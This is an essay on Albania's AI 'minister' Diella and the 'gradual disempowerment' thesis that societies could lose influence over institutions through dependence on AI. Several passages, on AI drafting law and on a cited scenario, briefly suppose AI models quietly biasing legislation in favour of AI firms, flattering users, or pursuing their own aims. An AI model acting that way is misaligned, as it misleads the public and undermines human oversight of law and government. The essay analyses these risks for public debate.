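No decree appointed Diella to any office. On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj signed decree 331, which made Edi Rama prime minister. Its second article, as translated in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, adds that he "shall also exercise responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the AI ministry. Three days later, decree 333 named 16 ministers, all human, and repeated Rama's responsibility for Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella,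 Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires members of the government to be natural persons. The government's website still calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

Rama is therefore responsible for setting up and running the system, but the decrees are less clear about who would answer to a company that lost a contract because of it. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the provisions on Diella, and the court refused by a majority on 8 October 2026.

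In reasons published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court said that an AI system cannot create, extend or take over a public power, so the official who holds the power remains responsible for what the system does. It also said that public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

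These are good principles, but they come from a case the opposition lost. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court did not rule that the arrangement was constitutional. The court held that the provisions were not general rules that it could review in this way, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. A business that lost a tender would have a more concrete complaint, but only if Diella had influenced that tender.

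There is no sign yet of an automated decision by Diella, Albania's virtual minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama has said, "We decide for her," according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. In September 2026 Reida Kashta, head of the public procurement agency, said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been finished, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Diella's work is still on the citizens' portal, where it has had more than 3 million interactions and helped with 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026).

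Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone misused the platform. But even though software cannot take bribes, whoever sets its criteria or controls its data could still favour a bidder, and the result would look impartial.

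Rama's latest plans are more modest than his first promise. In November 2026 he presented a centralised procurement system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he also said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. This could be a better safeguard than an official reviewer, because a losing bidder knows its own offer, has a reason to look for mistakes and can challenge them in court. It would work only if the bidder could also see the winning offer and the criteria the AI system applied.

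The new system would also be harder to remove than a chatbot. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, so companies would no longer have to gather documents for each bid. Once ministries and bidders relied on those files, suspending Diella could hold up public contracts across the country. To meet the court's demand for a way to suspend the system, Albania would then have to maintain a second way of running tenders.

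## Dependence on AI and the loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole economies, governments and cultures could come to depend on AI, much as Albania's public contracting may. People would gradually lose influence over these institutions, perhaps permanently. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, holding legal rights or disobeying its owner.

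### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees it. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have a less visible influence because institutions cannot function without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter more.

People do the economy's work and buy what it produces. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends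 to disappear with them.

AI could replace people in all these roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complicated ones. If AI systems could do almost any mental work, workers would have far fewer jobs to move to. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to keep some work through comparative advantage, but perhaps at very low wages.

Competition would reward organisations that replace people with AI. If one insurer lets AI agents settle claims in minutes while another has staff check each claim, the second will be slower and more expensive, and must copy its rival or lose customers. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence. Employers also pay taxes and social security contributions on human workers but not on AI systems. If young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train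 for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

People could try to use one institution to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government would no longer need their taxes. The AI firms could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax.

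In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. The milder outcome is easier to believe, because the worse one also requires governments to let their citizens go without necessities.

### A government that lives on AI firms

Taxes show how this could change the relationship between a government and its voters. Suppose a country has a national income of €100 billion, with €60 billion in wages and €40 billion in profits. It taxes wages at 35% and profits at 20%, and spends everything it collects. AI then raises national income to €150 billion, but wages fall to €30 billion.

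At the old tax rates, the government would collect €34.5 billion. If public spending grows as fast as national income, the government needs €43.5 billion, so it raises the tax on profits to 27.5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | €21 billion | €10.5 billion |
| Tax on profits | €8 billion | €33 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 72% | 24% |
| Share of revenue lost while half the workers strike | 36% | 12% |

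The change is larger than the table shows. Before AI, a strike would also have cut profits because companies needed their workers, but with AI, much of the economy would keep running during a strike.

Now suppose five AI firms of equal size earn €80 billion of the profits. Each would pay €4.4 billion in tax, about a tenth of the government's revenue. A single firm could put almost as much revenue at risk by threatening to move its profits abroad as half the country's workers could by striking.

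Citizens could still vote, and a government that wanted to win the next election would have to please them. But it would lose less money by ignoring them between elections or by rigging an election. If it also used AI for policing and administration, it would need less cooperation from officials who might object.

Economic models support parts of this example. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises output by 12%, but the government's deficit grows by nearly 1% of output. This happens mainly because income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less. The model assumes everyone keeps a job, so it probably understates the shortfall. If foreign investors own the new capital, the government loses even more.

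*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a tax on robots would miss most of the money because robots stay where they work, but a multinational can book its software profits in another country. A tax on domestic AI revenue would reach those profits. In the paper's simulation, a tax on payments to foreign AI owners produced the lowest inequality when the government gave the proceeds directly to citizens, though this added nothing to public savings.

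Taxing AI firms is therefore the obvious remedy, but it also creates the dependence. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to introduce it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. However, a government that relied on this tax would want AI use to keep growing, much as the British Treasury had reason to protect the East India Company's income.

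### The experience of oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them rely on oil. According to the usual theory, oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of powerful people, which reduces pressure for democracy.

*Position* overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate the milder outcome, in which people live fairly well but have little say in government.

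Researchers disagree about whether oil holds back democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They compared each country with its own past so that lasting differences between countries, such as Norway and Iraq, would not distort the result. They found no link between greater reliance on natural resources and authoritarian government, and some of their calculations suggested that resources helped democracy.

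Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

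Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Oil held back democracy only once rulers controlled the money. If the same is true of AI, it matters a great deal who collects the profits. A government that taxed AI heavily might neglect its citizens, while one that let the profits go abroad might be too poor to help them.

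The dispute continued after this exchange. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy worldwide, but that the relationship varies a lot between regions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

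Established democracies seem to cope well with oil wealth. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with similar countries that had none. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but not where it was already strong. Norway, Canada and Denmark have remained stable democracies. A country may not need long experience of democracy to avoid this harm. Schmoll and Swenson (2023), in *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse*, point to Timor-Leste, which became independent only in 2002 and is among the most oil-dependent countries.

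There is reasonably good evidence that oil money can help an authoritarian government stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it can turn a democracy into a dictatorship. This should only partly reassure voters in democracies, because every oil state has still needed some human workers. In Norway, for example, most people have jobs and pay tax, and the government needs them as nurses, soldiers and officials. We therefore cannot learn from oil states how a government would behave if AI could do all of that work.

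### AI as a user and maker of law

A democracy could try to protect itself with laws that require human oversight or ban AI systems from spending money on politics. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) explains why such limits might not last. Kolt expects advanced AI agents to be subject to the law but also to use it, by making contracts and perhaps going to court. Kolt also expects them to help write, interpret and enforce the law.

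AI systems already help write laws and court opinions. In 2023, a city council in Brazil passed a ChatGPT-written law about water meters. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and some American federal judges use it for research and for drafting opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models with helping write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour.

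This is circular, because AI systems would help make the rules meant to control them. Suppose a legislature asks an AI model to draft capital requirements for AI-run companies. The agency in charge uses the same model to summarise public comments, and a judge uses it to research a legal challenge. If the model is slightly biased towards lower requirements, that bias will affect all three stages, even if nobody planned it. Kolt thinks this is a real risk because most AI agents are likely to run on a few models.

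Laws could also become too complicated for people to use. AI systems might change rules faster than anyone could learn them, or give reasons that no human could follow. They might enforce the law so thoroughly that every minor offence led to a penalty. Kolt worries that this would make civil disobedience impossible, and that people who tried to challenge a law might face punishment before a court could hear them.

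One remedy Kolt discusses is having advanced AI systems check whether others obey the law. That is of little use if both systems have the same weakness, as the AI manager in Project Vend showed. Kolt also points out that large companies have long influenced the laws that govern them, with mixed results. Using AI to draft a law is far less worrying while legislators understand the text and have staff who could write it without AI. Both conditions are easy to check today, but a legislature that wanted to save money might cut the staff.

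### Whether ownership and votes would be enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response, raises probably the most serious objection. If AI systems did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned them. Competition pushes companies to use AI, but not obviously to let the AI keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to humans.

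The response therefore argues that a few people will probably end up with most of the power. Its guess is that well-behaved AI systems leaving all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The leaders of the largest countries and AI companies are few enough to negotiate with one another, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control.

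Kulveit and colleagues cite the example of English landowners, who had wealth and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Similarly, owning most of today's assets may not be enough to keep power when a new source of wealth appears. However, the landowners lost power to other people, so the example better illustrates a shift in power between humans than the end of human influence.

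The two outcomes might feel much the same to most citizens, because someone who owned no shares would have little influence whether a billionaire or an AI system made the decisions. Even shareholders would be in a weaker position than they are now. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends needs the government to protect those dividends.

A right can also remain in law after its holder can no longer use it in practice. British monarchs must still approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. Voters could likewise keep electing politicians who had little choice but to accept what their AI systems recommended. This loss of power could be harder to notice than that of the English kings, who lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution.

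*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a way in which nearly everyone might lose influence. In its scenario, about 20 AI companies compete for customers, who prefer systems that flatter them to systems that tell them unwelcome truths. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to sometimes pursue their own aims, and adopt beliefs that justify this. The few who object use less AI and fall behind. The scenario is plausible, but it requires AI systems to be at least slightly misaligned.

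### Resistance, delay and AI advisers

People might also resist losing their jobs and influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse, where lost jobs lead to lost political influence, which leads to more lost jobs. Jedlička thinks they leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that usually accompany such large changes. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before it arrives.

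Protests succeeded against England's exam-grade algorithm, but a gradual loss of influence would probably draw attention as slowly as the Robodebt and Horizon scandals did. American laws against AI personhood also show resistance, but they are aimed at AI systems with legal rights, and people could lose their influence to systems without them.

Institutions may also have time to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* because they expect AI to spread through society slowly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people will understand a gradual problem much better once it begins, and will have better AI systems to help solve it.

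Slow adoption would help, because voters could see the early effects while they still had the power to respond. But it would not remove the pressure on companies and governments to replace people. A problem that develops over 40 years can also be hard to fight, since no single step seems worth reversing.

AI advisers could help citizens use the time. An adviser that understood tax law and read every bill could give an ordinary voter the kind of advice that only large companies can now afford. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors.

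The effect of AI advice on human control depends on whether the advice serves the person who receives it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how people use AI models and looked for conversations that could weaken a user's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. It also warns that if people working with AI produce things faster and more cheaply than people working alone, employers will choose the AI users even when the work does not reflect those users' values. More and more of the economy's output would then differ from what anyone wanted.

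### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, separately from labour and capital. They would also measure how many major company decisions AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. In politics, they suggest tracking how complicated laws have become and how well elections and other democratic methods still influence policy.

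Most of these figures measure how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. A hospital that let AI schedule every operation might respond to its patients better than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. It describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls a loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover it. But a single score for everyone does not show how that influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a society where most people have some influence or one where a small elite has nearly all of it.

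*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares more exact measures of control. One, called POWER, is roughly the best result a person could expect, averaged over many goals they might have. However, a person can score highly on it through luck rather than control. For example, a woman whose government paid her a generous income whatever she did would score highly, although she controlled nothing.

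Another measure, called empowerment, is how much a person's choices change the future. If voters can choose among four parties and each would reliably bring a different policy, their empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits of information. If all four parties would follow the same AI system's advice, it is log₂ 1, or zero. Empowerment comes much closer to measuring what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it doesn't account for what voters want, so a choice among four terrible policies would still count as 2 bits.

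Better measures would help test the theory, which can otherwise seem to fit almost any outcome. Rising wages would not count against it, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI can do every job. Prosperity would not either, since people could be rich but powerless.

Some observations would count against this theory. If the share of tax that comes from wages halved in several democracies over 20 years and their governments still changed policy when voters changed their minds, the comparison with oil states would look wrong for democracies. If companies that kept strict human oversight competed successfully with rivals that dropped it, the competitive pressure to drop oversight would be weaker than the theory requires.

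Governments could test their dependence on AI more directly. Once a year, a ministry could switch off an important AI system for a week and have its staff run the service by hand. If the staff managed, the ministry could still do without the system. If they failed, it would find out while it still employed people who remembered how to do the work.
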